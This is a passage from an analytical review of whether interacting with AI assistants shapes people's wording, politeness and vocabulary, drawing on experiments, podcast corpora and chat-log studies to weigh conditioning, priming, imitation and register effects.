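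Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. Average daily use was 4.4 minutes with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one. Two thirds of the increase from text to the expressive voice also appeared with the neutral voice, so most of it may simply reflect how long it takes to speak and listen.

None of this shows that users change their wording, since someone could open a chatbot forty times a day and phrase every request as they always have. But frequent use does give any reward for a particular wording more chances to reinforce it.

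### When the reward stops or the listener changes

If users keep saying a phrase because it is rewarded, they should say it less once the reward stops. The decline may be slow, particularly if the reward was irregular, so a phrase that persists for a week after the reward stops has not necessarily become a habit.

Software updates could provide a natural test. Fabes and colleagues note that companies sometimes change their models without telling users, so a phrase that helped last month may no longer help. Researchers with access to the same users' prompts from before and after such a change could check whether those users gradually stopped using the phrase. The phrase would need to have made a noticeable difference before the change, which rules out most variations in tone.

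It is harder to predict how users will speak to a new listener. The American Scientist article describes experiments in which Norman Guttman and colleagues used food to train pigeons to peck a disc lit in one colour, then stopped the food and varied the colour. The birds pecked fastest at the original colour and much more slowly at one whose wavelength differed by only 10 nanometres. By analogy, curtness learned with Alexa should carry over most to other smart speakers, less to a human agent in a text chat, and least to a friend across the table. It should also carry over more to people as assistants come to sound more like them.

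But animals can also learn to respond differently in different situations. Skinner and Charles Ferster trained a pigeon to peck in a different rhythm for each of nine patterns on a disc. A person should be able to use one manner with Alexa and another with colleagues, especially if colleagues react badly to orders. So operant conditioning gives only limited support to Walk's fear. It predicts some carryover at first, which other people's reactions should then reduce.

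Researchers have tested little of this on people who use assistants. The studies of tone varied the user's wording and measured the assistant's replies. Testing operant conditioning requires varying the replies to see how the user's wording changes, then removing the reward and continuing to measure. In the closest experiment on whether learned speech carries over to a new listener, children were taught to say "bungo" to make a slow-talking character speed up, and many later tried the word on a parent.

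Anecdotes lack the comparison needed to test whether operant conditioning is the explanation. Gaskin's daughter was more likely to get an answer from Alexa when she left out "please", which fits the theory. But no one then gave her a device that worked better with "please" to see whether she would start saying it again.

### Following advice

People also change how they write because someone tells them to. In a foreword to Skinner's 1969 book, David Palmer points out that people learn to drive to Boston by looking at a map or asking for directions, not by wandering around and getting a little closer on each trip.

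Skinner distinguished rule-governed behaviour, which follows instructions or advice, from behaviour shaped directly by its consequences. His example was a blacksmith who works the bellows because of what they do to the fire, and an apprentice who never sees the fire and works them by reciting a poem of instructions. The two might pump in much the same way. Similarly, two users might write the same prompts without "please", one because typing it never made a difference and the other because a colleague said it wasted electricity.

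Someone who follows a rule may pay little attention to its results. They may keep using a useless phrase for years, then drop it the day they read that it doesn't work. Most beliefs about tone probably spread this way, as rules people pick up from others. The effects of tone are usually too small to notice, so people who think threats help are unlikely to have learned this from the assistant's answers.

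Advice and experience can also both contribute to a habit. Palmer notes that someone may first do something because they were told to and later keep doing it because it works. A user might copy "no preamble" from a list of tips, then keep using it because the replies get shorter.

An experiment could separate the effect of rules from that of conditioning. Researchers could tell a random half of users that an assistant responds better to full sentences, and make this true for an independently chosen random half. If users followed the advice even when it was false, rules would be the main influence on their wording. If users who received no advice still wrote more full sentences when these got better replies, that would be good evidence for operant conditioning.

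A defender of Skinner could answer that people follow advice because doing so has brought rewards in the past. That may be true, but it changes the claim, because the rewards would then come from a lifetime of taking advice, and the assistant's own replies might have had nothing to do with the user's new wording.

### Are people conditioned to say "delve"?

The Communications of the ACM article describes people's uptake of chatbot words as operant conditioning. It credits social scientists with coining the term for this kind of adaptation, although Skinner was already using it in 1948. According to the article, people use words that appeal to them or that signal intelligence or some other social advantage.

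That could describe reinforcement, if speakers use "delve" more often because it impresses their listeners. But the article offers no evidence that it does, and Levin Brinkmann, one of the researchers it quotes, describes imitation instead: "People unconsciously imitate and emulate others around them." Imitation depends mainly on hearing or reading the word before using it, whereas operant conditioning depends on what happens afterwards.

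To call people's use of "delve" operant conditioning, researchers would have to show that saying the word brings a consequence, that the consequence makes people say it more, and that they say it less when the consequence stops. An experiment could test this by having everyone read the same chatbot-written text and then talk to a partner. For a randomly chosen half, the partner would show more interest whenever they said "delve". For the rest, the partner would show just as much interest, but at moments unrelated to the word. If only the first group came to use "delve" more, and used it less once the partner stopped showing extra interest, it would be fair to call the change operant conditioning.

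Even then, the reward would have come from a person. A chatbot probably gives much the same help to someone who asks it to "delve into" a subject as to someone who asks it to "look at" one, so it has little opportunity to reinforce the word. And if people pick up "delve" simply because they keep reading it in chatbots' answers, they may not need a reward.

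## Priming, imitation and adjustment to the listener

People can also change how they speak because a word is fresh in their minds (priming), because they copy those around them (imitation), because they switch to a register that suits a listener they think is limited, or because they want to teach the machine something. None of these requires the assistant to respond better to one wording than to another. But they lead to different predictions about how people will speak when they aren't using the assistant, which is what matters for how they treat each other.

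### Wake words and priming

Priming makes people more likely to use a word or sentence form they have recently heard or read. If assistants affect speech mainly through priming, the effect should appear in the next thing a user says to another person, then fade as the user encounters other words.

Wake words are a good place to study priming because users have to say them before every request. *Excuse Me, Robot* (Williams, Grollman and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Amazon first developed a mode in which requests to Alexa had to include "please", then switched to praising politeness after advice that the requirement would probably backfire. The researchers worried that "Hey Alexa, please" leads naturally to a command, such as "play a song". "Excuse me, Alexa" leads more naturally to an indirect request, such as "could you play a song?"

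To test this, they had 30 students give four food orders each to Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a pretend restaurant. Students who had to say "Hey Pepper" made an average of 2.33 indirect requests, compared with 3.73 for those who had to say "Excuse me Pepper". This is weak evidence. The Bayes factor was 2.49, which means the results were about two and a half times as likely if the wake word mattered as if it didn't. The two groups rated Pepper's competence almost identically, so any effect of "Excuse me" probably didn't come from making the robot seem more capable.

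Wen, Barton and colleagues (2022) added a third wake word, the robot's name followed by "please", and tested all three on 90 people who typed their requests in an online chat. The "please" wake word led to far fewer indirect requests than "Hey" or "Excuse me", which led to similar numbers of them. The same pattern appeared in messages to human teammates, although people with the "please" wake word said "please" to them more often.

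Wen, Hanson and colleagues (2023), in *Fresh Start*, repeated the comparison in person with 69 people, mostly science and engineering students. Each participant sat in a room with Pepper and two people playing delivery drivers. For each of ten orders, the participant had to get Pepper to tell the kitchen what to cook, then send the right driver to an address. The instructions on the screen ("Get Pepper to do this") avoided suggesting any particular wording. These are the average shares of requests in each group:

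| Wake word | Participants | Indirect requests to Pepper | Requests to drivers with "please" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Excuse me Pepper" | 21 | 74% | 29% |
| "Hey Pepper" | 25 | 68% | 14% |
| "Pepper, please" | 23 | 27% | 46% |

The wake word almost certainly affected how people spoke to Pepper, with a Bayes factor of 50. It didn't seem to affect how often they made indirect requests to the drivers, which ranged from 74 to 86 percent across the groups. There is weaker evidence that it affected their use of "please" with the drivers. The "please" group differed from the "Hey" group with a Bayes factor of 7, but the "Excuse me" group couldn't be clearly distinguished from either.

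Wen and colleagues explain these results by two kinds of priming. "Pepper, please" primes the command form, and this influence may end with the sentence. The phrase also primes the word "please", which stays in mind for the next request to a driver.

Priming may not be needed to explain the effect on sentence form, because a command is the easiest way to finish a sentence that has to begin with "Pepper, please". The repeated "please" looks more like priming, but operant conditioning could also explain it. Pepper responded only to people who used the wake word, and these participants said "please" ten times and got what they wanted. A better test of priming would have Pepper say "please" itself and respond to any wording.

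Each request to a driver also came moments after a request to Pepper, and the whole task took five to seven minutes, so we don't know whether participants would have kept saying "please" more often after they left.

The measure of indirectness has problems too. The researchers counted "I need" as indirect, along with "Could you". They also left out requests that contained only a keyword, such as "Hey Pepper, cheeseburger", which most resemble the curt commands that worry parents.

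Wen and colleagues offer two explanations for why indirect requests carried over to people online but not in person. The online participants may not have believed that their human teammates were human, or may have treated everyone in the chat as part of one system. If so, they would probably have used the robot's wake word with the humans too. They seem to have done this with "please", but the online study did not report whether they did it with "Hey" or "Excuse me".

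The other explanation is that people are more considerate face to face. Online, 6 to 44 percent of requests to humans were indirect, depending on the wake word, compared with at least 74 percent in person. If nearly everyone already says "could you", a wake word can't make requests much more indirect. But these figures fit both explanations, since people who doubt that a teammate exists will probably be blunt too. Wen and colleagues suggest repeating the in-person experiment in a setting that discourages indirect requests. If they are right that people are more considerate face to face, carryover should be more common in work chats than in conversations at the dinner table.

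### Imitating a chatbot's vocabulary

Imitation can last much longer than priming. People pick up words from friends or television and use them for years, whoever they are talking to. If users imitate chatbots, the chatbots' words should turn up in conversations between people and stay in use for as long as speakers like them.

Written text is poor evidence that people's own vocabulary has changed, because a chatbot may have written it. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words AI favours became more common in news writing in 26 languages and rarer in 8 after ChatGPT's release, but some journalists may have drafted their articles with a chatbot. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) makes the same point about academic writing, which mixes text that a model drafted or edited with text by people whose own vocabulary has changed.

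Unscripted speech is better evidence. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversations, with data up to April 2026, in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). They trained a classifier, about 90 percent accurate, to screen out scripted episodes. To identify words typical of ChatGPT, they had OpenAI's models polish human-written texts and noted which words became more common.

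They then had to estimate how often podcasters would have used these words if ChatGPT had never come out. For each word, they built a synthetic control, which is a weighted blend of other words whose use had followed the same path over the six years before ChatGPT's release. They picked these other words from ones that ChatGPT neither overuses nor avoids. Any gap between the real word and its synthetic control after November 2022 is their estimate of ChatGPT's effect. Here are their estimates for "delve":

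| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | Last six months of data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science and technology | 44% above control | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Sample of all categories | 9% above | 35% below |

In sports podcasts, "delve" was already 7 percent below its control in the earlier period. Communications of the ACM mentioned religious podcasts as a niche where AI's words had spread, but the current analysis excludes them because only 16 percent of those sampled contained enough dialogue.

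Podcasters now use "delve", the best-known example of AI changing how people talk, less than they otherwise would have. They still use "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" more than expected. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 rose in science and technology podcasts in the first 18 months and 8 fell.

Around the time "delve" peaked in mid-2024, OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o in the free version of ChatGPT, and people had begun to treat the word as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's newer models used it less. When GPT-3.5 polished research abstracts, the odds of "delve" appearing went up about 380-fold, but with GPT-5 they went down. Less exposure could explain a return to the old level, but a drop well below it suggests that some speakers are avoiding the word, which priming alone would not predict. Whether people imitate a chatbot's word seems to depend partly on how they think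 it makes them sound.

Other researchers have found smaller or less consistent changes in speech. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found that words such as "significant" had become more common in talks at machine learning conferences, but speakers often script such talks. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts about science and technology, with equal numbers of episodes of each podcast from before and after 2022. The 20 AI-associated words they tracked became about 23 percent more common on average, compared with 3 percent for their synonyms. Six of the 20 became less common, including "realm", which many people consider a typical chatbot word.

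In the same data, "delve" rose by 47 percent, but the rise wasn't statistically significant. The podcasts contained only about 30 uses of "delve" before 2022 and 50 after, so even a large change could be due to chance. The result is probably consistent with that of Yakura and colleagues, who found a 44 percent rise in the much larger collection.

It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT caused these changes. Anderson and colleagues point out that many of the words were already becoming more popular before its release, so the models may have learned an existing trend and amplified it. They also suspect that "align" rose partly because people were talking about aligning AI with human values. To test whether an existing trend explained the changes, Yakura and colleagues repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, and found no comparable change after any of them.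 A gradual trend is therefore an unlikely explanation, but something else that happened around the time of ChatGPT's release could have contributed.

Neither team followed the same speakers over time, so a change in who was speaking could also explain some of the rise. In the data that Anderson and colleagues used, Lex Fridman's interview podcast makes up 21 percent of the words from the earlier period and 31 percent from the later one. If its speakers have always used "surpass" more than others do, the average would rise without anyone changing how they talk. Yakura and colleagues found much the same rise in "delve" when they dropped the channels that used it most, but the mix of speakers could still have changed, because podcasts start and stop and have different guests every week. A speaker who never used a chatbot may also have picked up the word from a colleague.

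Yakura and colleagues tested whether people pick up words from a chatbot in an experiment with 496 participants. In a game, the chatbot described one of six pictures and participants guessed which one it meant. The researchers had secretly assigned the chatbot one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After each guess, participants described the picture aloud. They used the chatbot's word 61 percent of the time and its synonym 17 percent of the time.

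Participants then did three minutes of unrelated puzzles and described new pictures for an imagined human player, with no chatbot present. They still used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent. When they had to choose between the two words, they chose the chatbot's 63 percent of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

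The game didn't reward participants for their choice of words, since it gave them feedback on their guesses but not on their own descriptions. So an assistant can change its users' vocabulary without operant conditioning, at least for a few minutes.

Yakura and colleagues argue that the chatbot's words had become entrenched in the participants' vocabulary. But a word still in use after three minutes of puzzles may only have been primed. Participants also had some reason to keep the game's vocabulary, because the new pictures were for a future round. The researchers acknowledge that they captured only an early signal. Recording the same people in ordinary conversation a week later would be a better test. People have little reason to resist saying "mug", but they may be less willing to copy a manner of speaking that offends their friends.

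### Repeating an AI's mistakes

People can also copy an AI when it is wrong. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had participants diagnose a made-up disease from pictures of tissue, using a simple rule such as "the patient has the disease if the sample has more dark cells than light ones." Some participants also saw a label that supposedly came from an AI. The label was right for most samples but always wrong for those with 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light ones.

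In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the labels got 2.21 of the ten misleading samples wrong on average, compared with 0.69 for those who worked alone. The next two experiments tested what happened when the AI went away. These are the error rates on the misleading type of sample:

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second experiment: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
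| Second experiment: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

Vicente and Matute suggest two reasons why the errors continued. Participants may have stopped looking carefully at the samples while the AI was helping and been slow to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI's labels. The researchers also showed them samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the instructions did not cover. Participants who had used the AI leaned towards the answer it would have given, choosing it for an average of 3.72 of five samples in the third experiment, compared with 2.65 in the group that had not yet used the AI. Carelessness alone should have produced errors in both directions, so at least some participants had probably learned a new rule.

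In the third experiment, 81 percent of participants said they had noticed the AI's errors, so knowing that an assistant is unreliable may not stop people from imitating it. But this was a judgment task that lasted one session, and the participants had no training in reading tissue samples and little at stake. It shows that an AI's influence can persist after people stop using it, but the influence was on diagnosis, which is quite different from picking up a curt tone.

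### Speaking to a limited listener

People adopt more of a machine partner's vocabulary when they believe that it is a computer, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). This suggests that the copying is not purely automatic, since automatic copying should not depend on that belief. One plausible reason is caution, since users can be fairly sure that the machine will understand a word it has already used.

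Speakers who adopt a register change their whole way of talking to suit the listener. They slow down for a foreigner or raise their pitch for a baby, then go back to normal when they talk to someone else. A register for machines should therefore disappear as soon as the user turns to a person, and come back when they return to the machine.

Cohn, Barreda and colleagues (2024), in *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, tested this with 117 adults and children aged 7 to 12. Participants said sentences to a human experimenter and to an Amazon Echo. Both followed the same script, which included a staged mishearing about one time in six. They would then say, for example, that they weren't sure whether they had heard "bead" or "beat".

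Participants spoke more slowly and at a higher pitch to the Echo than to the person. Children raised their pitch more than adults did, especially after the Echo misheard them. When either listener had heard correctly, people said the sentence faster the second time, but they sped up less for the Echo.

The person and the Echo made the same mistakes, so participants were not just reacting to how well each listener was doing. They seem to have expected the machine to perform poorly before they spoke to it. Children have good reason to expect this, since a voice assistant in one study cited by Cohn and colleagues responded correctly to only half the queries of children aged 5 to 10. The child participants were no more likely than the adults to say that Alexa seemed like a real person, so their higher pitch probably didn't come from thinking of it as human.

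Operant conditioning could have played a part before the experiment began. If a child has found that Alexa understands a higher voice better, Alexa's presence may now trigger that voice. Comparing experienced users with people who have never spoken to a voice assistant would help test this. If the newcomers changed their speech just as much from their first sentence, they could not have learned to do so from Alexa's responses.

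These results concern the sound of speech, but Coelho (2026) studied its wording and politeness. German speakers assembled an IKEA shelf with either another person or a robotic arm, which they believed could converse but which a person secretly controlled. Participants gave the robot more commands, but also made more conventional indirect requests, such as "could you". With people, they asked for information more often and softened their requests in subtler ways. People may therefore speak to machines more formulaically as well as more bluntly.

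The register explanation is the most reassuring of the four for parents, because a child who speaks differently to Alexa and to an experimenter in the same session already knows that they are different listeners. But Cohn and colleagues did not test whether children who use Alexa a lot speak to people differently than children who use it less.

### Teaching the machine

Some users may change their behaviour for the machine's benefit. For example, someone might thank a chatbot in the hope that it will learn good manners from them. If that is their only reason, they will probably stop once they know that the chatbot is no longer learning.

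The best-known test of this is *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), which reports five experiments using the Ultimatum Game. Participants decided whether to accept splits of money proposed by another person or an AI, and the researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. According to the researchers' university, Washington University in St. Louis, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, with payouts of $1 to $6. Participants who thought they were training an AI rejected unfair splits more often, and continued to do so after the researchers told them that their decisions were no longer training it.

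Teaching alone does not explain why they carried on. They may have come to care more about fairness, but some may not have believed the announcement, and others may have wanted to stay consistent.

Reinforcement by money can't explain the persistence either. Players got nothing when they rejected an offer, so this reinforcement should have led them back to accepting low offers. The satisfaction of punishing an unfair proposer could also reinforce rejection, but people who had never tried to train an AI would presumably feel it too.

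The players never had to phrase a request, but someone who is polite to a chatbot in order to teach it might likewise stay polite for a while after learning that it doesn't remember them. Researchers haven't tested this with everyday requests yet.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these influences can act on the same person. A child might raise her voice for Alexa on the first day because she thinks it is hard of hearing, and do so more often by the tenth because speaking loudly worked. To separate the influences, researchers need to change one thing at a time: which words the user hears or reads, what the user believes about the listener, whether the user thinks the listener is learning, and whether the listener responds better to a particular wording. They also need to record the same user with other people, both straight afterwards and some weeks later. The table lists what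 each explanation predicts and what would count against it.

| Explanation | What should produce the change | What should happen with people once the assistant is gone | Observation that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priming | Recently hearing, reading or saying a word or sentence form | It appears in the next conversation, then fades | The change is just as strong weeks later, with no reminders |
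| Imitation | Repeated exposure to a word or manner that the user finds appealing | It lasts until the user stops liking how it sounds | Users change just as much without meeting the assistant's wording |
| Register | Believing that the listener has trouble understanding | It stops at once and returns with the next machine | Users speak the same way to a machine and a person when both respond identically |
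| Teaching | Believing that the machine learns from the user | It stops, since people are not the ones the user wanted to teach | Users behave the same whether or not they think the machine is learning |
| Operant conditioning | Getting better responses, or saving effort, with one wording | It appears most with similar listeners and fades if they don't reward it | Users change just as much when no wording brings any advantage |

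## What chat logs show about changes in prompting

Only experiments can properly separate these influences, and the people in chat logs were not randomly assigned to different kinds of chatbot. But the logs contain what people wrote for their own purposes, sometimes over many months. Researchers can use them to check whether prompts have changed and, in some collections, whether individual users changed how they prompt.

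### Prompts from 2023 and 2025

Šekrst and Karlić drew their 2,000 prompts from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users had made public with the chatbots' share buttons. Two language models labelled the prompts, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels. The first five rows of this table give shares of all requests, including questions, while the last row covers only requests for a task.

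| Feature | Example | 2023 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politeness marker | "Translate, please" | 16.2% | 10.9% |
| Command | "Translate the song" | 34.1% | 28.0% |
| Question that asks for a task | "Can you translate this song?" | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Fragment | "Translation into French" | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| Pasted material with no instruction | The lyrics of a song | 3.9% | 7.6% |
| Names the task | "Summarize this article" | 62.9% | 48.0% |

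The fall in politeness is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. But commands also became rarer, and one would expect more of them if chatbots were teaching people to give orders. Prompts that are hardly sentences, such as pasted blocks of code, became more common, and these are neither polite nor commanding.

Such bare prompts leave little room for a "please", so their growth could explain some of the fall in politeness, but not much. Even assuming that none of them contained a politeness marker, the share of other requests with one still fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent. The decline in questions probably explains some of the rest, because the researchers counted "could you" and "would you" as politeness markers.

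The largest change was a fall of 15 percentage points in the share of prompts that named the task. Someone who has been asking for translations, for example, might paste in a text and write only "here is the song". Šekrst and Karlić think users have learned that the model will work out what they want. Later prompts in a conversation tend to leave more unsaid than first ones, and the 2025 sample contains more later prompts, but that accounts for only about one of the 15 points. Among first prompts alone, the share that named the task fell from 67.6 to 55.4 percent.

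All of these people chose to share their conversations, and they may have picked ones that went well or were funny. If they picked differently in 2025 than in 2023, the shared prompts could differ even if private ones had stayed the same.

The trend may also depend on the kind of user. Šekrst and Karlić found the opposite results on the same features in a preliminary sample of prompts associated with r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum where people discuss how to write prompts. They give no figures, and people who post prompts on a forum have probably put more work into them than usual. If enthusiasts are becoming more explicit while casual users become less so, a sample's average will depend on how many of each it contains.

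### Bluntness in 2026

A much larger study gives a more recent picture. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, between 25 April and 9 May 2026. Anthropic ran the conversations through Clio, a tool that has a model label each one and gives researchers only the totals. The model rated the user's manner in each conversation:

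| Rating | What it means | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blunt | Terse commands or bare requests, with no softening and no acknowledgment of the replies | 81.5% |
| Neutral | Matter-of-fact, without politeness markers | 11.6% |
| Polite | "Please", "thank you", hedges or appreciation | 5.6% |
| Rude | Dismissive, condescending or hostile | 0.9% |
| Deferential | Excessively polite or apologetic | 0.4% |

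Blunt and neutral users are hard to tell apart, since neither says "please", and another model might have labeled them differently. Shao and colleagues could not check the labels against the conversations. They had refined their definitions on other chats, using ten for each feature they studied. The more dependable results are that only 6 percent of conversations were polite or deferential and fewer than 1 percent were rude, so people who leave out courtesies are rarely hostile.

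The 6 percent doesn't show a further fall from the 10.9 percent of 2025, because the earlier figure is a share of prompts and the 6 percent is a share of whole conversations. If each prompt had a 10.9 percent chance of containing a politeness marker, 44 percent of five-prompt conversations would contain at least one. The model probably rated many conversations with a single "thanks" as blunt or neutral. The users also differ, since one group talked to Claude in private and the other shared their ChatGPT conversations.

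### Changes within a conversation

People may also change how they address an AI within a single conversation. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn in which people became less polite as an interaction went on, and did so faster with an AI than with other people.

Mitiaeva and Xiao studied accommodation, which is how closely each speaker's message resembles the one before it. Their score averages four kinds of similarity: shared vocabulary, the rate of function words such as "the" and "of", the rate of words such as "please" and "sorry", and emotional tone. They applied it to 15,881 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their data. For comparison, they used 10,784 conversations between people.

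Users' messages became slightly less like the chatbot's as conversations went on. The effect was tiny, with a correlation of −0.05, and similarity rose in 48 percent of conversations and fell in 52 percent. The chatbot's replies became less like the user's messages by somewhat more, with a correlation of −0.13. In the human conversations, similarity also fell at first, but then levelled off.

Users do not seem to write more like a chatbot the longer they talk to it. This doesn't contradict the experiment in which people picked up single words from a chatbot, because someone can adopt "mug" while their messages otherwise stay quite unlike the chatbot's. The comparison with human conversations is less secure, because those were between equals chatting about topics they had been given to read about, whereas ChatGPT's users mostly wanted something done.

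### How an average can fall though nobody changes

New users could account for the whole fall in politeness between 2023 and 2025. Suppose that the people who used ChatGPT in 2023 carry on exactly as before, with a politeness marker in 16.2 percent of their prompts. Newcomers are blunter from their first day, at 9 percent, and by 2025 they write 74 percent of all prompts. The average is then:

0.26 × 16.2% + 0.74 × 9% = 10.9%

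This matches the 2025 figure, although no user has changed. The newcomers' 9 percent politeness rate and 74 percent share of prompts are invented, and other pairs would work as well. If newcomers were polite in 5 percent of their prompts, they would need to write only 47 percent of all prompts. But if they were polite in 11 percent, no number of them could bring the average down to 10.9 percent, and some of the earlier users must have become blunter or left. Measuring how polite people are in their first weeks with a chatbot would therefore narrow down the explanation considerably.

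A change in what people use chatbots for could have the same effect. Someone might write a courteous prompt when asking for advice about a friend but paste in an error message with no other text when fixing a program. If that person takes up programming, the average politeness of their prompts falls, even though they write each kind of prompt as they always did. The way people ask does seem to vary with the task. Shao and colleagues found that conversations about high-stakes tasks had almost twice as many turns as those about trivial ones, and that the requests in them were about 20 percent more specific on the team's scale.

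### The same people over six months

Researchers have to follow individuals over time to find out whether they change. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used Microsoft's records to follow 11,905 users of Bing Copilot, its search engine's chatbot, between April and September 2024. They left out anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months, so most of the rest were probably new to it. They also deliberately included many heavy users, who would be rare in a random sample.

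Researchers divided the days on which each person used Copilot into quarters and compared the first with the last. People's sentences became 6 to 10 percent longer, and the share of tasks they completed rose by 0 to 2 percent. The changes in Copilot's users as a whole were about three times as large as these individual changes, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Heavy users already differed from light users at the start, rather than diverging as they used Copilot more.

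The way people used Copilot changed mainly because new people joined. Over the six months, looking up simple facts fell from 62 to 49 percent of conversations, while requests to write or edit something rose from 6 to 12 percent. Hicke and Tomlinson checked whether newcomers caused the shift by looking at people who used Copilot on only one to four days and so had little time to change. Those who joined late already differed from those who joined early, in the same direction as the overall trend.

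This composition effect occurred in a real chatbot within six months, which makes a similar explanation for the fall in politeness more plausible. It doesn't confirm that explanation, because Hicke and Tomlinson measured the length of messages, their subject and purpose, and whether the chatbot completed the task, but not courtesy, which can change even when the subject of a request doesn't.

Hicke and Tomlinson point out that small average changes can hide users who changed in opposite directions. Because they divide each user's days of use into quarters, they would also miss quick changes. For someone who used Copilot on 48 days, the first quarter covers 12 days, so a user who adapted in the first two or three chats would appear not to have adapted at all.

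### Settling on a few ways of asking

Users seem to adapt quickly. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 139,535 chats from 7,955 WildChat users between April 2023 and May 2024. They looked only at the first prompt of each chat and separated what the user wanted from how they asked for it. For example, "Please write a Python program" becomes "Please [request]", a form that could also be used to ask for a poem or a letter.

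They then measured how different two forms were. A language model turned each form into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. Forms that resemble each other have arrows pointing in similar directions. The distance between two forms is:

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the arrows

Identical forms have a distance of zero. Forms from two different users were about 0.16 apart on average, while successive forms from one user were 0.08 to 0.11 apart.

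For most of their analysis, Zhu and colleagues used the 2,032 people who had at least ten chats spread over at least 15 days. They counted a form as new if it was more than 0.125 away from every form that the user had tried before, and counted new tasks in the same way. These formulas closely fit the average user's totals after *i* chats:

forms = 1.004 × ln(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450

tasks = 0.645 × *i* + 0.898

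After five chats, the average user had tried about 2.2 forms and 4.1 tasks. After 20, the totals were 3.5 forms and 13.8 tasks. Zhu and colleagues describe this as users settling on two to four forms within about five sessions. Users still tried new forms after that, but slowly, while they kept bringing new tasks at a steady rate.

That curve alone does not show that users became more consistent, because someone who always picked at random from the same four ways of asking would also run out of new ones early. Comparing each user's chats with the same chats in shuffled order gives more convincing evidence. Successive forms became more alike as users gained experience in the true order, but hardly did in the shuffled order. The shuffled chats came from the same people, so the result is not just due to repetitive users staying longest.

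One user settled into a blunter style of prompting over their first seven chats. The first two prompts contained "please", the third began with "i need", and the remaining four were bare requests. This is a single example, and the move towards bluntness may not be typical.

Users' ways of asking differed from one another about as much after many chats as they had at the beginning. If one way of asking had worked much better with ChatGPT, users should have converged on it. Instead, each person seems to have found a way that worked and kept using it. This fits with the weak feedback users get from a model that answers almost anything.

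People also addressed the chatbot differently depending on the task. Their chats seeking emotional support differed most from their usual way of addressing it, by nearly twice as much as a random selection of their chats did. Coding chats had the second-largest difference. So someone can have several stable ways of addressing the same chatbot, and a count of their courtesies will depend on which tasks it includes.

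### Whether an early "please" leads to later ones

Zhu and colleagues also argue that users' first few chats influence how they write long afterwards. Of the regular users, 318 wrote "please" at least once in their first five chats and 1,593 did not. In their later chats, the first group used "please" 29 percent of the time and the second group 2.5 percent. The gap was similar for "can you", at 23 percent against 2 percent.

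The obvious alternative is that some people are simply more polite. To see how far that could go, imagine users who never change and learn nothing from their early chats. One in ten says "please" in half of all chats, and everyone else says it in one chat out of 50. The politest tenth will almost all say it at least once in their first five chats, and so will about 10 percent of the rest. Here is how these imaginary users compare with the real ones:

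| | Imaginary users who never change | WildChat users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Said "please" in the first five chats | 18% | 17% |
| Later use among those who did | 27% | 29% |
| Later use among those who didn't | 2.2% | 2.5% |

A fixed difference between people can therefore produce nearly the whole pattern. Early experience may still have had an influence, but the gap is not evidence of it.

Zhu and colleagues were aware of this problem and tried to solve it with a regression. For each word, they modelled the odds that a user would include it in their *k*th chat:

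log odds = β₀ + β₁ × early use + β₂ × *k* + *b*

Early use is 1 for people who wrote the word in their first five chats and 0 for everyone else. The term *b* varies by person and is meant to capture how inclined each user is to say the word anyway. With *b* in the model, the odds of using "please" were 79 times as high for people who had used it early. The paper concludes that early experience matters beyond differences between users.

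The regression can't support that conclusion. Early use and the disposition to be polite are both fixed for each person. The model assumes that *b* is unrelated to early use, but polite people are much more likely to say "please" in their first five chats. The estimate for early use therefore includes much of the difference in disposition. The same regression would show an effect among the imaginary users, even though their early chats didn't change them.

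Zhu and colleagues also do not say whether they excluded the first five chats from the outcome. If they included them, early use partly predicts itself. They compared "please" with a comma and the letter "b", and people who used those early were only about twice as likely as others to use them later. But people probably differ more in their manners than in how often they type a "b", so this comparison doesn't rule out disposition either. The paper says that its data cannot settle questions of cause.

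A chatbot's developer could settle this by randomly showing half of its new users an example prompt with "please" and the other half the same prompt without it. The two groups would have the same mix of dispositions, so any difference in their prompts months later would have to come from the example.

The estimate for β₂ is more informative because it measures change over time. The odds of "please" rose by 0.06 percent with each chat, or about 6 percent over 100 chats, while the odds of "can you" fell by about 18 percent over 100 chats. So regular users did not gradually give up "please" as they gained experience. This counts against the idea that the effort of typing it slowly discouraged them, or that long use of ChatGPT made people steadily curter. But an estimate of a steady trend could miss a sudden drop in the first few chats, like that of the user who stopped using "please" after two.

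### Moving to a new model

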